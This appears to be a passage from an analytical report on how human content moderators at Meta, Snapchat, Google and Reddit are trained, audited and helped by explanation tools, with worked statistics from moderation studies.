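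The guidance was in English. The Oversight Board recommended translating it, noting that the Known Questions often relied on features of US English that might not apply in Arabic. Meta took no further action, according to its *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing Pictures*, and had answered an earlier, similar request by pointing out that its reviewers were fluent in English. But a reviewer who understands a question about English grammar may still not know how to apply it to an Arabic sentence.

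Guided questions don't help if reviewers can't see the content they need to answer them. In a 2025 case, a user had spread a poem containing reclaimed slurs over several images, and the reviewer had to judge one image without access to the others. The Oversight Board considered it virtually impossible for the reviewer to recognise that the slurs were used in a permitted way. The 2019 investigation had found much the same problem with captions.

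Literal questions can also cause reviewers to miss attacks. In another case, the Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove a post the company had left up, and asked it to tell reviewers that the policy covers implicit references to protected groups if people would reasonably understand them. A reviewer who looks only for the name of a group would answer "no" to question 1 and leave such a post up.

### What a record of the answers would be worth

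The best argument for fixed questions is that the answers can show where a decision went wrong. If auditors find 100 wrongful removals and 70 of them have a wrong answer to question 4, trainers know to work on that question. In both the wampum belt case and the Arabic case, Meta couldn't explain the errors because reviewers hadn't recorded their reasons. Meta measured accuracy for hate speech as a whole, but not for posts that quote or condemn it, so reviewers could have done badly on those posts without much effect on the overall figure.

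Fixed questions should also make the job easier to learn, because new reviewers can practise one question at a time and a trainer can see which one they misunderstand. Reviewers reportedly found the pilot easier, which fits with this, although that doesn't show they used it accurately.

Meta objected to recording reasons for keeping posts because it takes time, so people would review fewer posts, and because reviewers would need extra training to do it consistently. The time does matter. If a review takes 30 seconds and another question adds five, a team that could handle 20,000 posts will handle about 17,100. In a ranked queue, the 2,900 posts it no longer reaches will be the least urgent, but some will still be violations.

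Meta could avoid most of this extra work by asking reviewers for reasons on only a random sample of the posts they keep. If they keep 12,000 posts and give a reason for one in 50, the company gets 240 reasons for about 20 minutes of work in total. Only some of those posts will fall under an exception, and experts would have to check them. But Meta said it lacked any easy way to find such posts, and sampling would give it a useful collection within a few weeks.

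### Posts that fit none of the questions

Posts that the tree wasn't designed for are harder to deal with. The 2019 auditors noted that Facebook's reviewers couldn't depart from the wording of a policy, even for a post that seemed to fall within its spirit. They could only refer the post to more senior staff. Facebook wanted this strictness because it reduced bias and kept decisions consistent, but the auditors thought it also led to blunter rules.

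Vague exceptions don't solve the problem. Facebook's hate speech policy once had an exception for humour, and the auditors recommended dropping it because reviewers would disagree about what was funny. Facebook replaced it with a narrower exception for satire, which it defined in detail. In a decision on nudity in Indigenous cultures, the Oversight Board similarly preferred a clearly defined exception to Meta's discretionary allowances, which users could neither predict nor easily obtain.

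Sometimes a reviewer correctly applies a rule that is wrong. In a 2025 case from Kenya, Meta removed a comment on national politics because it contained the word "tugeges", which the company treated as a slur. The Oversight Board found that the word shouldn't have counted as a slur at the time. An audit against Meta's slur list would have marked the reviewer's decision as correct. The rules also change. In January 2025, Meta revised its hate speech policy, and the Oversight Board called the changes "hastily announced", according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board criticizes company's 'hastily announced' hate speech policy changes*. After such a change, someone has to check every question in the tree against the new text.

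A tree can also send a post to someone with more time or knowledge instead of ending in "keep" or "remove". For Indigenous nudity, the Board suggested that ordinary reviewers could escalate posts when they saw objective signs such as a relevant hashtag or a cultural symbol. Meta already gives some difficult judgements to specialised teams, including those about veiled threats and attacks on religious ideas that might lead to imminent violence. The ordinary reviewer then only needs to recognise that a post might be an exception, which is much easier than deciding whether it is one.

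The person who wrote the post can also supply missing context. In a 2018 experiment, Meta let users add comments to a second appeal, but only 2% of the information they gave supported overturning the decision. Many users expressed anger or disagreed with the rules. In December 2020, Meta tried a menu of reasons and a text box, and the results suggested that extra context could change some decisions. Meta then considered a more specific menu for hate speech appeals, which would in effect ask users to answer question 4 themselves. Some would lie, but the reviewer could check their answer against the post.

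## Facebook's specialist reviewers: what training and experience change

In its second pilot of 2019, Facebook had a group of reviewers handle only a few types of violation for six months, using the same review tool as before. Reviewers normally checked each post against all of the company's rules.

Facebook told its civil rights auditors that these specialists became more accurate and wrongly removed fewer posts. The specialists also preferred the narrower job and left at a lower rate than was usual for reviewers at the same site. The final audit gives no figures for any of this and doesn't explain how Facebook chose the participants.

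Facebook nevertheless decided against full specialisation. It planned to give each reviewer a group of related rules, such as those on hate speech, bullying and harassment, so that nobody would spend all day on one kind of troubling post. It had recently agreed to set up a $52 million fund for US moderators who said the work had harmed them psychologically. A former Facebook moderator quoted in RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) said that ordinary users can scroll past a disturbing video, but moderators must "watch the video to the end". The pilot was too short to show how specialisation affects reviewers' long-term mental health.

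Broad groups of rules also mean shorter waits for review. Waiting times depend on a team's spare capacity, so splitting one team into four equally busy ones would make posts wait about four times as long.

### What the pilot may have measured

Specialists have fewer rules to learn and see more examples of each, so they probably get better at applying them. But a narrower job can also raise measured accuracy without any gain in skill. The Trust & Safety Professional Association's guide *Content Moderation Quality Assurance* counts it as an error if a reviewer acts against a post under the wrong rule. A general reviewer could correctly remove a threat and still be marked wrong for calling it bullying. A specialist with three rules has fewer chances to make that mistake. Facebook could have avoided this problem by scoring both groups only on whether each post was hate speech, and may well have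 done so.

Specialists may also miss violations outside their area. If a post contains an insult and someone's home address, a hate speech specialist could correctly decide that the insult isn't hate speech but overlook the address.

If Facebook compared the specialists' accuracy before and during the pilot, some of the improvement could also have come from its clearer guidance on posts that condemn hate speech, or from new guidance on the uses of reclaimed slurs that had confused reviewers most.

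Lower attrition leaves a team with fewer beginners, but this probably explains little of the gain. In a hypothetical team of 100, reviewers are right 85% of the time in their first six months and 92% after that. If the company replaces 40 people a year, about 20 are beginners at any time, and the team's accuracy is 90.6%. Halving departures raises it only to 91.3%.

### Practice cases and calibration sessions

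Companies publish little about how they train reviewers. The former Meta trainer in Burne (2026), *Former Meta trainer warns AI content moderation will not keep children safe*, argues that human reviewers remain essential, but trained AI systems rather than people. The outline of reviewer training is still fairly clear. New reviewers learn the rules and practise on made-up cases, like those in TSPA's *Content Moderation Simulation*. They then do real work under close supervision, a period the outsourcing industry calls "nesting". After that, according to a job advert in Jobright's *Trust & Safety Training & QA Specialist jobs in United States*, the trainer audits decisions every day, turns common errors into feedback, and leads calibration sessions for teams in different regions.

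In a calibration session, people compare their decisions on the same posts and discuss the ones they disagreed on. Researchers who build hate speech datasets run similar sessions. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) recruited people who knew Myanmar's politics but weren't necessarily experts on hate speech. After labelling a first batch of posts, each person discussed their disagreements on a call with a partner and a training facilitator.

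A useful practice batch needs many violations, including borderline ones. If nearly all the posts are harmless, partners can agree on almost everything without finding out that they apply the rule differently.

Some projects don't let annotators start until they agree well enough. For *HateDay* (2024), a dataset of tweets from a single day, annotators practised on 100 posts at a time until their agreement reached 0.7 on a measure similar to kappa. This is sensible, but a team can reach the threshold by luck. Suppose a team's true agreement stays at 0.6 and it has a 16% chance of scoring 0.7 in any one round. It would then have a 58% chance of passing within five rounds. Requiring two passing rounds in a row would make this much less likely.

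Practice doesn't always produce high agreement either. Annotators for *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) had three rounds of training, but their agreement on toxicity was still only 0.56. Röttger and colleagues' annotators reached 0.78 with detailed guidelines. The studies used different posts and labels, but clearer rules may sometimes help more than another round of practice.

### Hidden tests and second looks

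Once reviewers work on their own, a company can check them by having someone recheck a sample of their decisions. It can also add posts with known answers to the queue, which TSPA calls "reverse quality sampling". This lets the company test rare cases such as satire, but the test posts must look exactly like ordinary ones. That is difficult if reviewers normally look at a user's history, and older posts may not resemble what reviewers see now.

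*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a "golden set" of posts labelled by specialists. Pinterest measures how often reviewers agree with the specialists and with each other. If reviewers disagree with each other, the rule may be ambiguous or the training may have failed. If they agree with each other but not with the specialists, they probably share a misunderstanding, and Pinterest may need to retrain all of them on that rule.

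Pinterest's results suggest that its reviewers share some errors. On a golden set of adult content, the majority vote of three reviewers caught 4 percentage points more violations than a single reviewer. Pinterest doesn't publish the underlying rates, but one AI model caught 22.6 points more than a single reviewer (and wrongly flagged far more harmless posts), so the single reviewer caught at most 77.4%. At that rate, three reviewers with independent errors would gain almost ten points by voting. A gain of only four means that they often miss the same posts, unless a single reviewer catches fewer than about 60% of violations. Shared training could be the cause, or some posts may be hard for anyone.

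When a rule changes, Pinterest's specialists relabel the golden set, and the company tests everyone against the new labels. It would be wise to give the posts whose labels changed a separate score. TSPA lists a missed training update as one way a whole group comes to make the same mistake. Suppose one office misses the update for a new rule that changes the answer for 50 of 1,000 test posts. Reviewers there who used to be right 95% of the time will score about 5% on those 50 posts but still about 90.5% overall, which might be mistaken for a bad week.

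Audits can find errors like these, but someone still has to work out the cause and fix it. Training won't help if the cause is a bad rule or a report that never reaches a reviewer. ProPublica's 2017 test of 49 disputed posts included all of these problems. Facebook admitted misjudging 22 of the posts and defended its decisions on 19. It agreed that six others broke its rules, but no reviewer had judged them because users hadn't flagged them correctly or their authors had deleted them.

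Better training might have helped reviewers make the right decisions on the 22 posts they got wrong. It would not have changed their decisions on the 19 where they followed Facebook's rules, or brought them the six posts they never saw. One of the 19 was a photo that mocked a black man with racist stereotypes about food. Reviewers were right to leave it up under Facebook's rules because it contained no specific attack on a protected group.

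### Light training against long experience

In August 2023, while promoting GPT-4 for content moderation, OpenAI compared the model with moderators who had different amounts of training. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) argues that people interpret rules differently and can be slow to absorb changes. But in its test, GPT-4 only did about as well as lightly trained moderators, and experienced, well-trained moderators did better than both, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Proposes Using GPT-4 for Content Moderation*. The Decoder's *Content moderation might undergo a rapid transformation with GPT-4* reports that the experienced moderators beat GPT-4 in every category, though often not by much.

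The GPT-4 result is now out of date. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that by November 2026 Meta was saying its newer AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people. The gap between the two groups of people is still interesting, but OpenAI's better group had both more training and more experience. Its members may also have been more able, since people who are bad at the job tend to quit or be dismissed.

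Inexperienced people may see too many violations. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators judged whether texts stigmatised mental illness, and all three agreed on 62% of items. In the next round a newcomer joined two of them, and agreement fell to 39%. The newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of the items, compared with 30.0% and 24.7% for the other two. This was only one person, who might have found as much stigma even after years of practice. However, *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* cites a similar result from Waseem, who found that amateurs labelled more text as hate speech than experts did, even when both groups had training.

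People also differ before training. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* (2023) studied 109 people who labelled sexist tweets. Their politics, personalities and sexist attitudes all affected how often they agreed with experts. The same training may therefore lead to different decisions depending on whom a company recruits.

Most courses end with a test, which is another form of selection. In *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, 7,765 crowdworkers began the training and 1,138 (15%) passed the exam, which required them to get at least 18 of 21 tasks right.

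A test like that can make a useless course look effective. Suppose half the recruits are right 80% of the time and the other half 90%, and the course teaches them nothing. About 37% of the weaker half and 85% of the stronger half will pass by getting at least 18 of 21 answers right. Average accuracy is 85% among all the recruits but 87% among those who pass.

### Telling the causes apart

*Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025) randomly assigned 94 novice counsellors to practise on simulated patients, half of them with feedback from an AI system. The practice took up part of a 75-minute session. Those who received feedback came to see the importance of listening with empathy, while practice alone didn't have that effect. According to the study, feedback prevented a decline in empathy.

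The design would suit a moderation team well, although counselling isn't moderation and 75 minutes is a short time. Both groups would judge the same posts, but only one would learn which decisions were wrong and why. If the company gave everyone feedback, it couldn't tell whether people had improved because of the feedback or because they had judged more posts.

The other possible causes need different comparisons:

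| Possible cause of higher accuracy | A fair test |
|---|---|
| The course | Give it to a random half of new recruits, and to the rest a few weeks later. Before the second group starts, test everyone who joined, including those who would fail the exam. |
| Selection | Test all recruits before the course, and compare the early scores of those who stay with the scores of those who leave. |
| Experience | Follow the same people for a year with hidden test posts of equal difficulty, so that departures don't change the group. |
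| A narrower job | Take reviewers with the same training and randomly assign them to a few rules or all of them. Ask both groups the same question about the same posts. |

Facebook needed the last test for its pilot and may have run something similar. The test should also run long enough to show whether specialists tire of seeing the same kind of post.

Comparing a company's existing groups of reviewers is easier but can mislead. *Turbocharged* (Tîrnăcop, 2025) describes a common arrangement in which one tier of moderators handles clear cases and a second handles harder ones. The second tier could easily have a lower accuracy score than the first, even if its members are better at the job. At Facebook, the moderators' legal settlement required review sites to screen job applicants for resilience. If attrition fell after that, the screening might explain part of a drop that would otherwise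 be attributed to training or specialisation.

### The same post two weeks later

Reviewers can also disagree with themselves. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, asked 16 crowdworkers with instructions but no special training to decide whether each of 50 posts was offensive. When the crowdworkers judged the posts again two weeks later, they gave the same answer only 74.4% of the time. The researchers had chosen posts that earlier annotators disagreed about, so people would presumably be more consistent on ordinary ones.

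On average, two different crowdworkers agreed 68.3% of the time, about six points below the rate at which individuals agreed with themselves. If the crowdworkers had all held the same views and merely wavered on the same posts, the two rates would have been about the same. So only about six of the roughly 32 points of disagreement between people seem to come from lasting differences between them.

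This limits what a calibration session can do. Discussion may persuade a strict reviewer and a lenient one to compromise, but it will do less for people whose own answers vary, unless it also gives them a clearer rule. This inconsistency also limits accuracy. Someone who gives their usual answer to a hard post 85% of the time will repeat their previous answer about 74.5% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²), close to the figure in the study. Even if their usual answer were always correct, they would be right on only 85% of these posts.

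Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use the two kinds of agreement to work out why people disagree, but the experiment didn't confirm that this works. Their plausible idea was that people who stick to their own answers but conflict with each other probably have different values. If they also contradict themselves, the post is probably ambiguous or difficult. Two experts sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones, but their categories had no clear relation to the agreement figures, and the experts didn't agree much with each other.

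The study had no trained group, so it can't show whether training makes reviewers more consistent. A moderation company could test this by giving reviewers posts they had already reviewed, without telling them, before and after a training course. The results would also help it decide how to correct mistakes, since a reviewer who gets the same post wrong twice may have misunderstood the rule, while one who gets it right the second time may only have been tired or in a hurry.

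### When the target is the auditor's opinion

An accuracy target usually means a minimum rate of agreement with an auditor. In a tiny demonstration, Tîrnăcop had nine moderators review 15 posts, three to a post, and compared their decisions with a single analyst's. The moderators matched the analyst on 29 of 45 decisions (64%). The 16 disagreements could be the moderators' mistakes, the analyst's, or some of each.

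Auditors make mistakes, and *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews* (2023), a Google paper, describes human error as inherent in many audit procedures. If a reviewer and an auditor are each right on 95% of yes-or-no decisions, and their errors are independent, they will agree on only 90.5%. A perfect reviewer would agree with the auditor on 95%, so a reviewer could meet a 98% target only by predicting some of the auditor's mistakes.

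This isn't very hard if the auditor consistently errs in one direction. If an auditor wrongly thinks that 60 out of 100 permitted satirical posts should come down, a reviewer who keeps all 100 scores 40%, and one who removes them all scores 60%. Reviewers who could lose their jobs over a low score therefore have a good reason to start removing satire. If they went from keeping all 100 posts to removing them all, the company would see measured accuracy on satire rise by 20 points, while wrongful removals rose from none to 100.

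Frequent feedback makes it easier for reviewers to learn what the auditor likes without understanding the rule, especially if the auditor only marks decisions right or wrong. If the auditor has to name the part of the rule that applies, reviewers can at least check the reasoning and object to it.

Companies can test auditors with hidden posts too, using answers agreed on by several experts. They can also have a second auditor judge some posts without seeing the reviewer's or first auditor's decision. If the experts side with reviewers in most disputes about satire, the company should retrain the auditor and rescore the earlier audits.

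## Snapchat: what explanations do for professional moderators

In addition to general training, an explanation on the review screen can help reviewers judge a specific post. Most experiments on such explanations use people recruited online who have never moderated for a living. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) instead tested them on 25 working reviewers, none of them new hires, at Snapchat, a messaging and photo-sharing app.

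### Three screens

Each reviewer judged 2,400 English posts from a public hate speech dataset, in which annotators had marked why each hateful post was hateful. The reviewer saw 800 posts with no explanation, 800 with the text of the rule that the post supposedly broke, and 800 with tagged phrases.

For the post "immigrants are parasites", the rule text would be the same general paragraph about dehumanising comparisons shown for every post of that kind. The tagged version marks "immigrants" as the target and protected characteristic, and "are parasites" as the dehumanising comparison. The researchers varied the order of the screens and rotated the batches of posts between them, so that practice or an easy batch wouldn't favour one screen.

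| Compared with the post alone | Change in time per post | Reviewers who got faster | No clear change | Reviewers who got slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule text | +0.02 seconds | 5 | 13 | 7 |
| Tagged phrases | −1.34 seconds | 9 | 13 | 3 |

Reviewers took 18.14 seconds per post on average, so the tags saved 7.4% of their time. With that saving, a team with time for 20,000 reviews could do about 21,600. The rule text saved no time, probably because these reviewers already knew the rules. In a survey afterwards, 80% said they had looked at the rule text only when in doubt and 12% said they had ignored it, while 60% said they had used the tags consistently. Most (84%) preferred the tags.

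Of the nine reviewers who started the experiment with tags, three slowed down with them and two got faster. Of the 16 who saw tags later, seven got faster and none slowed down. The researchers think reviewers needed time to get used to the posts, and about half the reviewers said the slang or topics differed from those in their normal work. A longer trial on Snapchat's own posts might therefore find a different time saving.

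The tags were also unusually good. Annotators wrote them, and the researchers made sure that 80% of the posts were hateful and correctly explained, 10% were hateful but wrongly explained, and 10% were harmless but tagged with a violation. The best published model for producing such tags had scored only 53% on a measure that combines precision and recall. Current language models presumably do better. Even with the experiment's tags, some reviewers complained about mistakes and said they sometimes still had to read the whole post for context.

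Neither kind of explanation changed accuracy significantly. But accuracy isn't a very sensitive measure here. Since 90% of the posts broke the rules, someone who answered "violation" every time would have scored 90%, close to the 92% that the best reviewer scored without explanations. Also, the reference answers came from crowdworkers, while platforms normally treat their professional reviewers' decisions as the standard.

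### Explaining what a post implies

Much of the hate speech in the Snapchat experiment was explicit. In *BIASX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) tested explanations on posts where the offence is only implied. Their explanations name the group a post targets and state the stereotype. If someone tells a woman to let "one of the boys" carry a heavy object, for example, the explanation is that the remark implies women are physically weak. For a harmless post that sounds toxic, such as a complaint about rain that includes a swear word, the explanation is that the post contains profanity but no prejudice.

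The researchers recruited 454 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks. Everyone judged the same 30 posts, of which ten were easy, ten were subtly toxic and ten only sounded toxic. Some participants saw no explanation, some saw only the name of the targeted group, and others saw full explanations written by experts or GPT-3.5.

Expert explanations raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on subtly toxic posts, 7.7 on posts that only sounded toxic, and 4.7 overall. GPT-3.5's explanations raised it by 2.4 points on the subtly toxic posts, largely because they were right about only six of the ten posts. GPT-4 was right about eight, and newer models may well do better.

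Two of the researchers wrote the expert explanations, and two chose the hard posts. The expert explanations were all correct, so a participant could have done very well by believing every one. Most evidently didn't, because participants who saw them still misjudged more than a third of the subtly toxic posts. Blind acceptance alone therefore can't explain the gain, although some people may have accepted explanations without thinking.

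Unlike Snapchat's tags, these explanations slowed people down, by four or five seconds on a median of less than 11. Reading time isn't the main cause, because showing only the name of the targeted group, a word or two, added about four seconds. The name alone also didn't improve accuracy, and more participants found the task mentally demanding with it (56%) than with a full explanation (41%). A reviewer who sees "women" beside a remark about a heavy box has to work out the connection, whereas in an openly hateful post, a tag on the target mostly saves the reviewer from looking for it.

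### Marking slurs and moments in a video

Snapchat's reviewers said that in their ordinary work they were most often unsure because of slang, unfamiliar words or symbols, and missing cultural context. Tags on a word don't help much if the reviewer doesn't know what the word means. Facebook's slur highlights, with their clickable definitions, are better suited to this problem.

According to Meta's *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists*, the company keeps a slur list for each region or community, not just each language, because the same word can be an insult in one country and harmless in another. If a slur is in a different language from the rest of a post, the tool highlights it as belonging to another region's list. A reviewer of Spanish posts from Argentina might otherwise miss a French slur.

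The lists include guidance on permitted uses, such as condemning the slur or using it about oneself. But Meta leans towards removal in unclear cases, so a highlight could make a reviewer more likely to remove a harmless post. Meta gives no figures for how the highlights affect accuracy.

*A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews* (Deodhar, Ma and colleagues, 2022) reports figures for hints given to Google's video reviewers, who had hundreds of detailed rules to apply and too little time to watch every long video in full. The researchers first gave them a line graph of a classifier's scores along the video's timeline, so that reviewers could jump to the peaks. The graph covered only seven rules because more lines would have cluttered the screen.

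A later version also marked suspicious segments and suggested which of 18 rules each one broke. Reviewers could accept or reject each suggestion. The researchers set the threshold to catch as many violations as possible while keeping at least 40% of the suggestions correct, and the software showed only the highest-ranked ones. Two ordinary reviewers and one more experienced quality reviewer judged each video, and the experienced reviewer's decision served as the reference answer. On videos with hints, the results were:

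| Comparison | Precision | Recall | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line graph against no hints | +4.2% | +3.6% | −15.7% |
| Graph and marked segments against graph alone | +7.0% | +14.3% | −32.3% |

These are relative changes. If recall with the graph was 60%, an increase of 14.3% would take it to about 69%, not 74%. Google doesn't publish the actual rates.

The graph also cut review time by 14% on rule-breaking videos longer than ten minutes, and by 20% on those longer than half an hour. Adding marked segments made reviews 3% longer, but reviewers identified 24% more violating segments per video. When reviewers rejected a marked segment, they also provided better training data. Previously, if a reviewer marked nothing in part of a video, the model's developers couldn't tell whether that part was harmless or the reviewer had skipped it.

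### Softening the insults

*HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) changes the post itself, rather than adding an explanation, to protect moderators from its language. The tool hides the target of an insult and uses a language model to replace offensive phrases with milder ones. In one version, the moderator can click to see the original words.

In the experiment, 80 people in four groups of 20 judged 100 Korean news comments, half of them hateful. Only 11 of the participants had ever moderated an online community. The table gives each group's averages. The number of harmless comments deleted is approximate because it is calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

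| What participants saw | Accuracy | Hateful comments deleted (of 50) | Harmless comments deleted (of 50) | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording, with targets and insults highlighted | 79% | 31 | 2 | 18 |
| Hidden targets | 75% | 27 | 2 | 18 |
| Softened insults | 80% | 33.5 | 3.5 | 26 |
| Both, with the originals on request | 79% | 35.5 | 6.5 | 25 |

Park and colleagues report that the tool didn't harm accuracy and slightly improved recall, but the differences in recall weren't statistically significant. The group that deleted the most hateful comments also deleted the most harmless ones, and those mistaken deletions would matter more in a real queue with a smaller share of hateful comments. Individuals also varied widely. In the group that saw the original wording, one person deleted 5% of the hateful comments and another deleted 98%. With only 20 people in each group,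 the experiment could have missed a change in accuracy of several points in either direction.

The tool also did not make the work measurably less distressing. All four groups had similar levels of negative emotion and fatigue, although 75% of those who saw only softened insults felt that the softening had protected them. People who saw softened wording spent about 40% longer on the comments, which is one possible reason their distress was no lower. The three groups with altered comments also rated hateful comments as less severe, which could be a problem on a platform where the penalty depends on severity.

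### What wrong explanations do

One subtly toxic post in the BiasX experiment was a joke that in Alabama, a dating site and a family-tree site are the same website. GPT-3.5's explanation described it as a joke about two unrelated websites and left out the suggestion that people there marry their relatives. Of the participants who saw this explanation, 39.8% judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who saw none. This was one post out of 30, but Calabrese and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Han Wang and others in which wrong explanations also changed crowdworkers' minds about whether a post was hateful.

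Snapchat's reviewers seem to have been misled less. Each screen included 80 harmless posts, and misleading tags or rule text didn't significantly change how accurately reviewers judged them. With 2,000 judgements per screen, the study could have detected a large effect, but perhaps not one of two or three points. Accuracy was also unchanged on hateful posts with wrong explanations, but this is a much weaker test because a reviewer who believed the wrong reason for removing a hateful post would still have made the right decision.

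The Snapchat experiment does not establish that professionals are less prone to automation bias than crowdworkers, because every wrong explanation in it pointed towards a violation. No reviewer saw a hateful post with an explanation of why it was harmless. That kind of explanation misled people about the Alabama joke, and it might have misled experienced reviewers too. A fair comparison would give both groups the same posts with the same wrong explanations, including some that present hateful posts as harmless.

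An acceptance rate alone can't show whether reviewers checked the suggestions they were given. Google's reviewers accepted 35% of the suggested video segments, close to the 40% that the researchers expected to be correct, and Deodhar and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers were checking them. But if 40 of 100 suggestions are correct, a careful reviewer might reach 35% by accepting 33 correct suggestions and two wrong ones, while a careless reviewer who picks 35 at random would accept about 14 correct suggestions and 21 wrong ones.

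The improvements in precision and recall are better evidence of careful checking, as is the finding that 56% of the segments reviewers submitted didn't overlap with any hint. But the experienced reviewers apparently saw the hints too, since the researchers describe them as "looking beyond" the hints. If a hint misled both an ordinary reviewer and the experienced one, their agreement would have counted as a correct decision.

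People can also believe software has done things it hasn't. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people to judge disputes between customers and businesses on Dianping, a Chinese review site. Half saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had actually compiled them from the verdicts and reasons of the site's crowd moderators, so they were meant to be good advice.

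The researchers also added details to some disputes, such as a threat, an offer of compensation or a link that led nowhere. Without suggestions, five kinds of detail made people more likely to side with the business: appeals to rules, threats, offers of compensation, technical language and extra length. The suggestions weakened all of these effects except that of appeals to rules, which they strengthened. The useless links helped the business only among people who saw suggestions. One participant trusted the links more because they thought the AI had verified them, which no AI had done.

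The result for the links is tentative. Li and colleagues call it a new bias because the effect was statistically significant in one group of 25 but not in the other, which is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the groups. Suggestions that gave reasons against one side's case moved people significantly towards the customer, but those that gave reasons in favour of a side had no clear effect. So two sound explanations of the same verdict may influence people differently.

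### An accurate label that nobody used

Besides automation bias, people can misuse a label by giving it too little attention. This seems to have happened with accurate labels in an experiment in *COMPLLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 232 people online, paid them a bonus for each correct answer, and asked them to judge whether a chatbot's last reply in a conversation was toxic. Each person judged seven conversations on each of four screens. The reference answer was the majority verdict of a large pool of annotators, and every screen already showed the verdict of one demographic group from that pool.

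| What the screen added | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.8% |
| A model's label, "toxic" or "not toxic" | 48.2% |
| Features from HypotheSAEs, an existing method for finding patterns that predict an outcome | 48.0% |
| Signals from ComplLLM | 60.9% |

On the first three screens, participants did about as well as chance. Every screen showed the group verdict, which matched the majority 84.7% of the time in the researchers' test data, and the model behind the label was even more accurate. If the conversations in the experiment were typical, participants would have done far better by copying either the group verdict or the model's label.

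ComplLLM is a language model that the researchers trained to point out what an existing verdict has missed. They define the value of its signals as

value = best accuracy possible with the verdict and the signals − best accuracy possible with the verdict alone

On the test data, this difference was about 3 points (87.8% − 84.7%). By this definition, a signal that only repeats the reason for the existing verdict has no value, even if it is true. For instance, if annotators had called a reply harmless because it contained no insults, a useful signal might be that the reply condones violence.

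Participants gained 11 points from the signals, more than the theoretical 3, which was possible only because they had been using the verdict they already had so poorly. Some of the advantage may come from the presentation, since the signals came with a short excerpt from the conversation and a one-sentence explanation, while the HypotheSAEs screen only listed features. An accuracy of 61% on a yes-or-no question is still low, and trained reviewers with written rules might respond quite differently.

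### Judging first, seeing the score second

If a reviewer sees a score before deciding and then agrees with it, nobody can tell whether the reviewer would have made the same decision without it. For the same reason, Wikipedia's revert counts are weak evidence of how flags affect moderators' judgement. A simple remedy is to hide the score until the reviewer has given a first answer, then show it and let the reviewer change that answer.

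Suppose a reviewer's first answers are right on 900 of 1,000 posts. After seeing the software's label, the reviewer corrects 50 mistakes but changes 20 right answers to wrong ones, so the final accuracy is 93%. If the label had been shown from the start, the company would have known only the final accuracy. With both answers on record, it can look at the 20 posts where the reviewer switched to a wrong answer and perhaps stop showing labels on similar posts.

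Guo and colleagues suggest a similar use for ComplLLM, where a person decides first and the software then points out overlooked evidence. But they didn't test this on people. Their participants saw the signals from the start, as did those in the Snapchat and BiasX experiments, so the case for hiding the score rests mainly on reasoning. Hiding the score could also fail, because people who have committed to an answer may defend it against a correct hint.

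The delay would also slow reviewers down. If the second look adds five seconds to an 18-second review, a team that could handle 20,000 posts will handle about 15,700. Tagged phrases would no longer save time, since the reviewer would already have read the post without them. A company could reduce the lost time by showing the label only when it conflicts with the reviewer's first answer. If that happens on one post in eight, the team will still get through about 19,300. But reviewers will soon learn that a label means their answer differs from the software's, and some may start changing their answer automatically.

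Hiding the entire hint would make little sense for long videos, where its main purpose is to show reviewers where to look. Google could still mark the suspicious moment, so that the reviewer knows the software found something there, but hide the suggested rule until the reviewer has chosen one.

Even without a score, reviewers usually know that a post is suspected of breaking the rules. All three Snapchat screens described the post as reported and potentially harmful, and reviewers can infer much the same about any post in a review queue. Hiding the score can't remove that suspicion, but a company could weaken it by mixing in enough ordinary posts that reviewers stop expecting most of them to break the rules.

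## Reddit: volunteer moderators and the choice of cases for a second opinion

Reddit has more than 100,000 communities, called subreddits. Volunteers write the rules for each and, unlike reviewers at Meta, choose which reported posts to judge. One volunteer usually decides a case alone, and the rest of the team may never see it. A second opinion would catch some mistakes, but volunteers have little time, so the choice of which cases get one matters.

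### What reaches the queue

Reddit's moderation queue collects posts and comments mainly from user reports, Reddit's own spam filters, and AutoModerator, a program that looks for words and patterns chosen by a subreddit's moderators. Moderators can deal with a reported comment while reading the discussion, but only the queue lets them check systematically what AutoModerator has filtered out, so its mistakes go uncorrected if nobody reads the queue.

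*The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examines 4.3 million approvals and removals from 24 subreddits. Some of the automated mistakes were crude. AutoModerator removed one comment containing the word "entrenched" because a filter for transgender topics matched the letters "tren", and a racism filter caught a user who jokingly called themselves a "europoor". When a bot acted first in a case that moderators later disputed, it removed the item 95% of the time.

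Reddit plans to move away from keyword matching. Its new Rules Hub uses language models to judge whether a post breaks the intent of a rule, and moderators choose whether the tool flags suspected violations or removes them (Horne, 2026, *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*). Reddit had tested Rules Hub in more than 700 communities by August 2026. Rules Hub and related tools will eventually replace AutoModerator's enforcement functions, according to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026).

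A language model should have no trouble with "entrenched", but it will make other mistakes. Rules Hub offers previews and logs (Hutchinson, 2026, *Reddit expands test of moderation tools*). If a subreddit lets Rules Hub remove posts outright, someone will need to read those logs.

### Newest first, oldest first or worst first

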